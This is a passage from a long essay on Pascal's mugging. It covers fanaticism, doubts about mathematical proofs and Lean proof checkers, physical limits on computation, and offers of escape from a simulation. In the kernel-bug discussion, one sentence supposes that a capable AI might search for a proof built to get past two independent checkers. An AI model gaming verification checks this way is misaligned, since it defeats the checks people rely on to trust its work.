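Wilkinson also uses the result to argue against rejecting fanaticism. Suppose people who reject it rank some gamble no higher than a sure good when they know everything about the rest of the world. If they become uncertain enough about how well life went in ancient Egypt, the same gamble can dominate the sure good. They then have to change their ranking because of events that neither option affects.

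Wilkinson imagines someone who rejects fanaticism and could spend years studying the ancient Indus Valley to learn exactly how good life there was. Whatever they found would add the same amount to both options, so they would conclude that the gamble is no better. Yet before doing the research, they must say that it is better. Wilkinson thinks accepting fanaticism is less absurd than this.

### Principles that conflict

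Wilkinson's last argument relies on a principle that Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, calls Negative Reflection. Under this principle, if one option would be no better than another whatever the answer to some question, it is no better before anyone knows the answer. Russell proves that fanatics violate this principle too.

The proof uses a version of the St Petersburg game that Beckstead and Thomas build from fanaticism alone. Given any first prize, a fanatic must prefer a 1/2 chance of some larger second prize to the first for certain, a 1/4 chance of some still larger third prize to the second for certain, and so on. The game offers a 1/2 chance of the second prize, a 1/4 chance of the third, a 1/8 chance of the fourth, and so on. The fanatic prefers playing this game to receiving any one of its prizes for certain.

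Suppose there are two independent games of this kind, and the second has slightly better prizes. The second stochastically dominates the first, so it is better. But whatever finite prize the second game yields, the fanatic would rather have the unplayed first game. This violates Negative Reflection, because the second game is better than the first overall but not better given any of its possible results. Wilkinson therefore cannot use Negative Reflection against his opponents and keep fanaticism.

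Russell finds a similar problem with another argument for recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas compare creating some lives with a tiny probability to creating a trillion times as many with a trillion times the probability. The second option is obviously better. But suppose that the smaller number of lives will also appear in a distant galaxy in exactly the cases where the second option would succeed. In total, the first option gives the smaller population with a very slightly higher probability, and the second gives a far larger population with a slightly lower one. A timid theory implies that in some such case the second option is no better, even though nobody can affect the distant galaxy.

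This looks damaging, because distant events that are the same under both options should not change which option is better. Russell calls the general form of this idea Separability. He shows that it contradicts stochastic dominance if only the number of happy lives matters.

Let W be a St Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, with the usual probabilities. Let X and Y have the same probabilities but always one life fewer, so their prizes are 1, 3, 7 and so on. W is better than either. Now toss an extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y change places. This gives both games the right probabilities, and in every case

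X + Y = 1 + (2 × W − 1) = 2 × W

W is better than X and better than Y. By Separability, W here with the same result repeated in a distant galaxy must therefore be better than X here and Y there. Yet the two combinations always create the same number of lives.

Beckstead and Thomas could limit Separability to gambles with finitely many possible results. This would avoid the contradiction and still support fanaticism. But Russell asks why we should believe the limited principle once the general one has failed, since both rest on the idea that distant events are irrelevant. He does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

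*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that people cannot keep their intuitions against fanaticism in full generality, because those intuitions conflict with three plausible principles: preferences should not run in a circle, a minimal form of dominance holds, and any outcome could be better or worse. Arguing for fanaticism itself requires more contentious premises, and even these support only a weak version. Pascal could accept all three principles and conclude that handing over his wallet is sometimes permissible, without being required to do so.

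## How certain a proof of impossibility can make anyone

A payer who could prove that a promise is impossible would not have to choose between fanaticism and its rivals, because no small chance would be left to weigh. But proofs and scientific arguments can contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters when a probability is tiny. Let X be an event that some argument rules out or makes very unlikely, and let A be the claim that the argument is sound. Then

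P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. This figure is only P(X | A), the probability if the report's argument is sound, because its writers cannot allow for a mistake they have not noticed. A reader might think there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed and, if it is, 1 chance in 1,000 of the catastrophe. The case where the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. A report with a lower figure but the same chance of a flaw would hardly change this total.

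If the argument concludes that X is impossible, P(X | A) is zero and only the second term remains. Suppose Pascal has an argument that nothing could give one man 1,000 quadrillion happy days. He thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 10 trillion chance that the mugger will deliver. His credence in the promise is then 1 in 10 quadrillion, and the offer is again worth 100 days.

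One objection is that a flaw in an argument could just as easily mean that an event is less likely than the argument suggests. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but if the argument puts the probability near zero, almost any other figure will be higher. They add that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the doubt but never removes it.

### How often arguments are wrong

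Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a flaw from several kinds of record, including retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws should be higher.

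Dosing errors in hospitals give some idea of how often people make mistakes in simple arithmetic when lives depend on it. Across several studies, the median rate of drug errors was about 5 per cent, and between 15 and 40 per cent of those errors concerned the dose, so the rate of dosing errors was about 1 or 2 per cent. People who estimate risks probably calculate more carefully than busy hospital staff, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude better, and suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance of error per simple calculation. At that rate, an argument with 100 independent steps has nearly a 10 per cent chance of containing a mistake. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying errors.

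Mathematicians may do better, but hardly anyone has measured their error rate. Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* relies mainly on anecdotes, which suggest that proofs are wrong much more often than theorems. Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most of the new results in the papers it covered were true but that perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition. She could repair every paper without major changes to the theorems, except for a supposed proof of the continuum hypothesis.

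For the payer, P(not-A) may be large while P(X | not-A) is small. If half of all published proofs were wrong, but only 1 in 100 of the theorems with wrong proofs was false, a published theorem would have a 1 in 200 chance of being false. That chance is still far too high to justify a credence of zero. Marin Mersenne believed that 2^67 − 1 was prime, so a promise to split it into two smaller factors would have seemed impossible to him. In 1903 Cole split it into 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287.

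The 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 give a rough check on these figures. A sign error led to the retraction of three of the papers, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). That is about 1 in 240 after only a few weeks, which is within the range that Ord and colleagues quote for well-scrutinised biomedical journals.

### Whether anyone can be 99.99 per cent sure that 53 is prime

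In *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky applies a similar doubt to simple arithmetic. He holds that people who are 99.99 per cent confident of a claim should be able to make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. He thinks this level of confidence might be possible for "2 + 2 = 4", but not for "53 is a prime number", because anyone who made 10,000 varied statements of that sort would be wrong more than once. Confidence of 99.9999 per cent would require a million statements, or about a year of talking for 16 hours a day.

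In a post also called *Infinite Certainty*, de Blanc (2008) reproduces a chat in which he tested a friend who was certain that 7 was prime. The friend agreed to pay $100 if 7 ever turned out not to be prime, and then accepted the same terms for 11, 13 and other primes. He correctly refused 27, 33, 39 and 49, but then, having been awake for a day, he mistakenly accepted 51, which is 3 × 17.

*Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain*, a 2013 reply to Yudkowsky, attributes the loss to carelessness. If 53 were not prime, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root, which is less than 8. The only candidates are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and none of them divides 53. Someone who has just checked this can be more than 99.99 per cent sure that 53 is prime, even if they would become careless long before making ten thousand such statements. The reply credits Stuart Armstrong with the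 underlying point that someone can be this sure of one claim without being able to produce thousands of others like it.

Yudkowsky's test also gives awkward results for his own beliefs. He admitted that he could not make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. Yet he would have been much more alarmed by a device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world than by the collider. The critics therefore seem right that his test sets confidence too low, although they, like him, do not assign a probability of exactly 1.

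### Why a contradiction gets zero even from a bad proof

Under the ordinary rules of probability, the flawed-argument formula cannot give a contradiction positive credence, although it seems to give some to every impossible promise. Let X be the claim that there is a largest prime, and suppose the payer's only argument against X is bad. X is still contradictory, and so is "X and the argument is bad". Both terms of the formula are therefore zero, and so is P(X), however likely the argument is to be flawed.

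The formula works as Ord and colleagues intend when applied to a catastrophe, which could happen if the argument against it failed. But a largest prime could not exist even if every written proof against it were wrong, so a payer who gives it a positive credence does not see all the logical consequences of what they believe.

Goldbach's conjecture shows why such a payer need not be foolish. Suppose a payer with no proof either way tests every even number from 4 to a million and finds that each is the sum of two primes. It seems reasonable for the payer to become more confident in the conjecture. But if there is a counterexample, a finite calculation would expose it, so a perfect reasoner would already give the conjecture probability 0. If the conjecture follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and the reasoner is certain of those axioms, the reasoner would already give it probability 1. In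 either case, the tests could not change the reasoner's probability.

The same difficulty affects statements about a single large number. A 200-digit number is either prime or not, but a quick test can show that it is very probably prime. *probability a number is prime* (2010), a post on John D. Cook's website, explains that the uncertainty is in people's knowledge, because they have not done all the work. A complete list of 200-digit primes would remove the uncertainty, but the universe has too few atoms to store one. The post also raises the question of whether anyone should believe a reported chance of error below 1 in 10^50. By the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, nobody should, because the chance of a fault in the program or the computer is far larger.

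### Credences for unfinished mathematics

The usual rules of probability treat a claim as impossible if logic excludes it. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking instead proposes treating a claim as impossible for a particular person only if that person knows it is false. He points out that people can know *p* and know that *p* implies *q* without knowing *q*, because they have never put the two together.

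On Hacking's proposal, a payer who knows no proof or disproof of Goldbach's conjecture may give the conjecture a credence of 0.99 and a counterexample 0.01. If the payer later learns a proof, a counterexample becomes impossible for that person and its credence falls to zero. But people who have done more mathematics can sometimes offer the payer a bet that the payer is certain to lose, as de Blanc did with 51. The proposal is also too permissive, because it would let a payer give 0.5 to every unproved claim, including ones that a few minutes of checking would support.

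In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues describe a method that constrains such credences more, using an imagined market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so its price serves as a credence. Each day, a theorem-proving program adds to a list of proved statements, and the market sets new prices. The traders are computer programs that quickly choose what to buy and sell based on past and present prices.

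A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit. To build one, Garrabrant and colleagues add more trading programs each day, limit how much each may lose, and combine their orders. They look for prices at which the combined orders can gain almost nothing, however the statements turn out. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must change smoothly as prices change.

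Over time, the price of every provable statement approaches one dollar, and the price of every disprovable statement approaches zero. Prices can also move toward these values before the program finds a proof. Suppose the program will eventually prove every statement in some easily generated list, but takes longer over each one. If the market kept pricing new statements on the list at 60 cents, a trader that spotted the pattern could keep buying them and make unlimited profits, so the price of new statements must rise. If no fast trader can find a pattern in certain distant digits of π, the price of the claim that a given one is a 7 will settle at about 10 cents.

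Logical induction shows that a disciplined method can assign positive credence to a mathematical falsehood. But its guarantees concern the long run, and it is far too slow to run in practice, so Pascal cannot use it to work out how close to zero his credence in a particular falsehood should be today.

### A counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis

Suppose someone promises to produce a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are distributed. The function takes complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and equals zero at infinitely many points whose real part lies between 0 and 1. According to the hypothesis, every such point has a real part of exactly 1/2. A counterexample would be such a point with a different real part, and a finite computer calculation could confirm it.

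Suppose that in early November 2026 the payer thought there was 1 chance in 100 that the hypothesis was false, and 1 chance in 1,000 that the promisor would find a counterexample if it was. The payer's credence in the promise was then 1 in 100,000.

On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

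Suppose that the payer now sees 1 chance in a million that the certified proof fails to establish the hypothesis. Even then, the hypothesis would probably be true, so the payer returns to the old estimate of 1 in 100 that it is false. The credence in the promise becomes

1/1,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000,000,000

or 1 in 100 billion. A reasoner who saw every logical consequence of the axioms would have given the promise zero all along, and would have learned nothing from the proof.

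One chance in a million may well be too generous. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran several of the checks, put the chance of a problem at "approximately zero". The same article says that 12 referees spent four years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and ended up only 99 per cent sure it was correct. Thomas Hales, one of the proof's two authors, then led a project to check it by computer. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) says that this took about 20 years of human labour.

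One remaining doubt about the Riemann proof is whether the computer checked the right statement. The Xena post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. It also reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Such a mistake is unlikely for the Riemann hypothesis, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of it more than a year earlier, and experts had vetted the version in Lean's main library. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that version.

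The checking program, known as the kernel, might also have a bug. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another claim about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old copy of nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to two unrelated bugs, one in each program. If each checker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a bad proof, the chance that both accept it is one in a million only if their failures are independent. They may not be, because a capable AI may search for a proof that gets past both.

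The Riemann proof faced stronger checks than the false disproof did. Its checkers included con-leche and con-ron, which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, warns that a bug in the compiler or in the software that runs con-leche could still make it go wrong. Con-ron uses a different programming language, Rust, so the same bug is unlikely to affect both. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels also accepted a shortened proof of about 76,000 lines. This proof is a rewrite of the original, so it gives less independent support than one based on different ideas would. Rubinstein's account for human readers was still unfinished in late November.

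Even a correct kernel relies on axioms that could be inconsistent. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) cites earlier work showing that Lean is consistent if set theory remains consistent when we also assume that certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. No consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency, so some assumption always remains. If Lean's axioms were inconsistent, a correct kernel could accept a proof of anything, so a proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis that it accepted would not show whether the hypothesis is true.

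For most payers, the largest doubt comes from relying on reports of the proof. They have not run any of the checks themselves, and they may have misread the announcement or fallen for a hoax. Consulting more sources can reduce these doubts, but not to exactly zero.

### What a contradictory payoff would be worth

The payer needs a value for what the promisor offers, as well as a credence. If the promisor offers a round square cake, or a counterexample to a true hypothesis, there is no possible outcome in which the payer has it, and so there is nothing to value.

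In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If Pascal had a round square cake, it would follow that he was both in bliss and in agony, so no number would be the right value for the outcome. In the comments on *Infinite Certainty*, one reader asks how anyone could defend the claim that a world with a true contradiction can be described at all. People who refuse to be certain of anything may keep a tiny credence in such a world without describing it, but they can hardly say how good it would be.

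Hájek and Jackson discuss a similar gap in Pascal's Wager. If a person has no probability for God's existence, some of their options may have undefined expected utility. Even an infinite expected utility is not greater than an undefined one, because the two cannot be compared. A missing value causes the same problem as a missing probability, so the mugger cannot show that paying for the cake is better than refusing, and Pascal cannot show that it is worse unless he adds a rule for leaving out contradictory outcomes. If his credence in the cake is exactly zero, he can simply omit it, because it is not an outcome that might happen.

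On Hacking's approach, a payer who has not noticed the contradiction, having never seen Euclid's proof, can treat "I own the largest prime number" as possible and value it at 1,000 happy days. The calculation then gives a definite answer, although it rests on a mistake. The payer may really want something consistent, such as a number that would impress experts and bring fame. This could happen, because experts can make mistakes, and it has an ordinary value.

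The difficulty also disappears if the mugger offers a real prize on a mathematical condition. De Blanc's friend bet $100 on whether 51 was prime, and both men knew what the money was worth. Suppose the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days if the Riemann hypothesis is false. The days are possible even though the condition is not, and their value doesn't depend on the hypothesis. With the figures above, the payer still gives the hypothesis a 1 in 100 million chance of being false. If the mugger would then deliver with a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, the offer has an expected value of a millionth of a happy day.

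## Promises that known physics rules out, and offers of escape from a simulation

Only the laws of nature could rule out the mugger's promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's body could not last that long, and neither could the stars. But the mugger might run Pascal's mind as a computer simulation, which would need no food or sunlight. Whether physics allows the promise then depends on how much computing a happy day takes and how much the universe can supply.

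### How many happy days the universe could supply

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimates the most computing that all the matter in the observable universe could have done since the Big Bang. The estimate relies on the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a result in quantum mechanics. Under this theorem, a system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πħ elementary operations a second, such as flipping a bit, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. If matter has average density ρ, and light travelling at speed *c* has had a time *t* to reach us, the matter within reach has an energy of about ρ*c*^2 × *c*^3*t*^3. Multiplying by *t* and dividing by ħ gives

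operations ≈ ρ*c*^5*t*^4/ħ ≈ 10^120

Lloyd leaves out small numerical factors, so only the order of magnitude matters. *The Observer World* (2026) reports 10^121, although the figures it uses multiply to about 10^120.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) takes 10^16 operations a second as a rough value for a human brain. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a day of experience would take about 10^21 operations. Bostrom's 10^18 happy days would take about 10^39, a negligible part of the 10^120 available. The whole supply would be enough for about 10^99 days.

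Yudkowsky's 3^^^^3 lives would far exceed this limit of 10^120 operations, even if each life took only one. The number 3^3^3^3 is far smaller than 3^^^^3, but it has more than three trillion digits, while 10^120 has 121.

The figure for the brain is much less certain than that for the universe. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second are enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 are needed. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts 10^15. But Pascal also wants to be happy, and a faithful copy of his brain might need far more detail than performing tasks does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a range from 10^15 to 10^30.

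At 10^30 operations a second, keeping Bostrom's promise would take about 10^53 operations, and the limit would fall to 10^85 days. These estimates also count arithmetic operations, each of which requires many of Lloyd's elementary operations. If each requires 100,000, the limit falls to 10^80 days, still vastly more than the mugger offered.

Pascal's happy days would lie in the future, which Lloyd's estimate does not cover. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculate how much energy a civilisation could ever collect if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. They imagine machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Expansion carries distant matter out of reach and weakens the returning radiation, so the civilisation collects at most about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. The accelerating expansion also sets a minimum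 temperature, and therefore a minimum energy needed to process each bit. Dividing the total energy by the minimum per bit gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits, close to Lloyd's figure for the past. This limit assumes that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density.

One man also has to live his days one after another, so he could not use the whole supply. *The Observer World* counts about 8 × 10^60 Planck times since the Big Bang. Physicists have no complete theory of what happens at the scale of the Planck time, where gravity and quantum effects become equally important. If no step in a computation can be shorter than this, and a mind needs 1,000 successive steps for each second of experience, one man could have lived at most about 10^53 days since the Big Bang. Bostrom's promise requires far fewer days, and to finish them within the next 14 billion years, the simulation would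 have to run about 200,000 times faster than ordinary life.

A limit of 10^99 days would reduce the expected value of the St Petersburg game to about 330 days, but it does not help much against the mugger. If Pascal thinks the mugger has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of delivering any number of days up to the limit, a promise of 10^99 days still has an expected value of 10^83 days.

### Why a physical limit does not justify zero

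Pascal could give zero probability to promises above the limit only if he were certain that the limit holds. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, points out that physicists lack a "theory of everything", so nobody can rule out new phenomena that would allow more computing. Lloyd likewise leaves some questions open until physicists have a consistent theory of quantum gravity. Even a small chance that the limit is wrong gives these promises some probability, just as a possible flaw in a proof would.

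Physicists have sometimes been wrong about such limits. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued that the Sun had almost certainly not lit the Earth for 500 million years. The only energy source he knew that seemed large enough was gravity, which heats matter as it falls together. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old and runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody knew about in 1862. Thomson allowed that the Sun might last longer than he predicted if there were unknown energy sources.

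The ban on perpetual motion has held up much better. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines, and nobody has built a working one since. Radium gives off heat for years without any fuel, but the heat comes from energy stored in its atoms. The discovery of nuclear energy therefore refuted Thomson's estimate without making perpetual motion possible.

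Thomson had assumed he knew every important source of energy, but the ban on perpetual motion does not depend on such a list. Lloyd's limit relies on both kinds of claim. The Margolus–Levitin theorem applies to any system that obeys quantum mechanics, but the figure of 10^120 also depends on how much energy is within reach, which is easier to doubt. *The problem of what exists* also stresses that Lloyd's limit rises as the universe ages and more of it becomes observable.

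Even a law that has survived every test may turn out to hold only under certain conditions. Energy conservation, for example, is subtler in an expanding universe, where light loses energy as expansion stretches its wavelength. This doesn't help anyone build a perpetual motion machine, and two and a half centuries of failure justify a very low credence that anyone will, but not a credence of exactly zero.

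### A promisor from outside our physics

The mugger can also claim that our physics does not limit him, as Yudkowsky's stranger does with his "magic powers from outside the Matrix". Yudkowsky notes that this phrase is short for a complicated claim. For it to be true, our world would have to be a simulation, the computers outside would have to be able to run programs of any finite size, and the stranger would have to be in contact with someone who operates them.

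If all this were true, a limit based on the energy in our universe would not apply to those computers. Bostrom says the physics outside a simulation may or may not resemble ours. But living in a simulation would not show that its operators had unlimited power. Lloyd calculates that simulating our universe in full would take at least 10^120 operations, whereas Bostrom thinks the operators need to simulate little more than human brains and what people notice.

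Bostrom estimates that simulating all human history would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations. He assumes 100 billion people who live for 50 years each and 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second for each brain, but these figures actually give a total about ten times as large. The 10^18 happy days promised to Pascal would last more than 500 times as long as all those lives combined. Operators with enough computing power to simulate our history might therefore be unable or unwilling to give one man so much.

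An offer of escape can be far more modest. Suppose a stranger says that the payer lives in a simulation and that he will let them out for five dollars. The chance that the payment brings about the payer's release is the product of four factors:

- the probability that the payer lives in a simulation
- the probability that this stranger controls it, if so
- the probability that he can release someone or continue their life elsewhere, if he controls it
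- the amount by which paying raises the chance that he does so, if he can

With invented values of 1/3, 1 in a trillion, 1/10 and 1/1,000, the product is about 1 in 30 quadrillion. If the payer became certain of living in a simulation, the product would only triple, to 1 in 10 quadrillion. At 1 in 30 quadrillion, escape to another 50 happy years would be worth less than a trillionth of a happy day. If the stranger instead promised 10^18 happy days, the offer would be worth about 33 days. A tiny product is enough to dismiss the modest offer, but it isn't enough when the promised reward can grow without limit.

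### The probability that we live in a simulation

Bostrom's simulation argument concerns only the first factor. It considers "ancestor-simulations", in which an advanced civilisation simulates people like its ancestors. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations a second, so even with the corrected number of operations required, it could simulate all of human history in about 15 millionths of a second.

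Let *R* be the average number of ancestor-simulations for each civilisation that reaches our level, including those that die out or never run any. If each simulation contains about as many people as a real history, the fraction of people who live in simulations is

*R* / (*R* + 1)

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 civilisations reaches the advanced stage, that 1 in 1,000 of those wants to run such simulations, and that each of these runs a billion. Then *R* is 1,000, and 99.9 per cent of people live in simulations.

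Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: nearly all civilisations fail to reach the stage at which they could run many simulations of people like us, nearly all that reach it have no interest in running them, or we almost certainly live in one. In 2003 he thought it sensible to divide one's credence roughly evenly among the three. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives a "substantial probability" that we live in a simulation but declines to name a number.

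The argument assumes that simulated people can be conscious. Someone who thinks only living brains can be conscious may infer from their own experience that they are not simulated. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) discusses this view and the related objection that simulated water does not make anything wet. It replies that critics who think some physical feature matters to consciousness should specify it so that a simulation can include it. It does not claim that every simulation is conscious.

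Another objection is that a simulation would take too many resources. According to Bostrom, Vazza argued in 2025 that simulating the universe in full is nearly impossible. Bostrom replies that the operators could leave out most of the detail and fill it in when someone looks, as computer games do.

The argument's evidence about future computers comes from a world that may be simulated, which might also seem to undermine the argument. Bostrom answers that if we live in a simulation, the third possibility is true anyway, and if we don't, we can take the evidence at face value. This reply supports the conclusion that one of the three possibilities holds, but the payer still doesn't learn what the operators' world is like or what the operators can do for anyone.

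Inferring one's own credence in being simulated from the fraction of people who are simulated also needs support. Bostrom argues for it by analogy with a genetic sequence that has no visible effects. If 30 per cent of people carry the sequence, someone who has not been tested should have a 30 per cent credence that they carry it. This works only if people have no evidence about which group they belong to. If there are infinitely many people of both kinds, the fraction is undefined, so Bostrom proposes using their relative density instead.

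### From living in a simulation to getting out

Even a conclusive simulation argument would give little support to the stranger in the alley. Most people in a simulation would be ordinary inhabitants, and some of them would lie for money. Bostrom similarly thinks that, even if we live in a simulation, hallucination, faulty memory and fraud explain reports of "glitches" better than real glitches do.

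A real operator could easily provide better evidence. In one of Bostrom's examples, a window pops up in front of someone with a message saying that they live in a simulation and offering further information. Operators who wanted to stay hidden could prevent people from noticing anything odd, or edit their memories afterwards. A fraud could also claim to be an operator, so a man's word alone should hardly raise the payer's credence that he is one.

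The third factor may be much larger. The operators would have access to every simulated brain, and Bostrom suggests that they could "uplift" someone to their own level of reality or give them an afterlife in another simulation. If the stranger controls the simulation, continuing one person's life elsewhere might be easy for him. But the operators' world might itself be a simulation, in which case the payer would still be in a simulation after being uplifted.

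Paying also has to make a difference. Money inside a simulation is data, which an operator could create at will. Bostrom's mugger explains that he wants Pascal's money because it is worth a lot in the Seventh Dimension. The mugger in *Pascal's Muggle* wants a video of the encounter for a conference on decision theory. These motives are possible, but so are others. Bostrom mentions that operators might reward or punish people for their conduct, and an operator who did so might prefer people who refuse to pay for wild promises.

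Escape attempts might be dangerous. Bostrom reports Preston Greene's argument that if people found experimental evidence that they live in a simulation, the operators might lose interest and shut it down. Bostrom advises against trying to "hack the simulation" and thinks people in one should behave much as they would otherwise.

### Whether the payer or a copy gets out

To free a person from a simulation, the operator would have to copy the state of the person's brain and start it running somewhere else. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain's memory at about 10^15 bytes. If the operator leaves the original running, two people will remember handing over five dollars, and the original will still be in the alley while the copy is in bliss.

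On one view of personal identity, people survive if someone continues their memories and character in the right way. On another, they survive only if the same brain or the same unbroken process continues, so the payer has bought happiness for somebody else. Deleting the original would not help on this view, since it would kill the payer.

The first view becomes more attractive if the payer already lives in a simulation. Bostrom suggests that operators might correct mistakes by going back a few seconds and rerunning the simulation. A simulated person may therefore have been through many restarts without noticing, and anyone who thinks they survived those has less reason to fear a move to another computer. But surviving restarts does not settle what happens when both versions keep running, because the two lead separate lives and cannot both be the same person as the payer.

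If the payer cares only about their own happiness and gives a probability of 1/2 to being the person who gets out, the expected value of the offer is only halved. If a copy could never be the payer, the promise of personal escape would be impossible in the widest sense, like the round square cake, and regularity would not require a positive credence in it. But to give it zero credence on those grounds, the payer would need to be certain of a disputed theory of identity. Someone who values happy days equally, whoever lives them, does not face this problem, because a copy's happy days would count just as much.

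## Promises that no computer could keep

The operators of a simulation might have far more computing power than our physics allows, but there are some promises that no ordinary computer could keep. One is a promise to solve the halting problem, which means determining, for any program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. For instance, a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture will stop if and only if the conjecture is false, so anyone who could solve the halting problem could find out whether the conjecture is true.

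Turing proved that no program can solve the problem. If such a program, H, existed, it could take the text of any program and correctly report whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on whatever text it receives and does the opposite of what H reports. D would run for ever if H reported "stops", and stop if H reported "never stops". When D receives its own text, H's report is about D itself, so D's behaviour makes the report wrong in either case. Therefore H cannot exist.

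The proof does not rule out a device that works in a way no program can imitate, because D is a program and so could not contain it. Computer scientists call such an imaginary device a halting oracle.

### The universal prior

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to assign a starting probability to any series of observations. His method writes the observations as a string of 0s and 1s and uses a chosen programming language whose programs are also such strings. The universal prior of a string is the chance that a program whose bits are picked by tossing a fair coin prints something that begins with that string.

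A particular program of *L* bits turns up with probability 1/2^*L*, so short programs count for much more than long ones. If a program of 100 bits can print zeros forever, a string of a million zeros has a probability of at least 1/2^100. A typical sequence of a million coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself, so its probability is close to 1/2^1,000,000. An observer who uses this prior learns by discarding every program whose output conflicts with the observations so far. The observer then predicts what comes next from the remaining programs, in proportion to their weights.

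Nobody can calculate the universal prior exactly, because that would require knowing which programs will ever print a given string. A program that has printed nothing for a year may still print that string tomorrow. With a halting oracle, we could find out whether it will, so anyone who reasoned perfectly by the universal prior would already need something like one.

### Boxes for sale

In the mailing-list post *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagines that aliens contact Earth and announce that some laws of physics are uncomputable. They say they can make black boxes that solve the halting problem, each answering one question an hour. They give Earth a free sample and offer to sell more at a reasonable price, but nobody may open a box to see how it works. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. Many people want to buy boxes for their families,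 but the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud refuses to allow it. It reasons by the universal prior, so it declares that halting oracles have zero probability of existing and that the sample must have answered correctly by chance.

The guardian assigns probability zero because every hypothesis in the universal prior is a program. If the box answered every question correctly, no program could print its sequence of answers, since such a program would solve the halting problem. Correct answers let the guardian rule out some programs but not add new hypotheses.

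But the guardian can explain the box's success without luck. Suppose the scientists choose a year's questions in advance, one program for each hour, or 8,766 in all. Anyone who knew how many of these programs stop could run them all side by side until that many had stopped, and the rest would never stop. A number up to 8,766 takes only 14 bits. A program containing the list of questions, those 14 bits and some fixed instructions could print all the year's answers, although it might take longer than the age of the universe. The universal prior does not depend on running time, so it gives this program far more weight than 8,766 lucky guesses. The guardian should conclude that the box relies on a finite trick of this kind. It can expect many more correct answers, but it can never believe that the box would be right about every program.

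### Stronger machines

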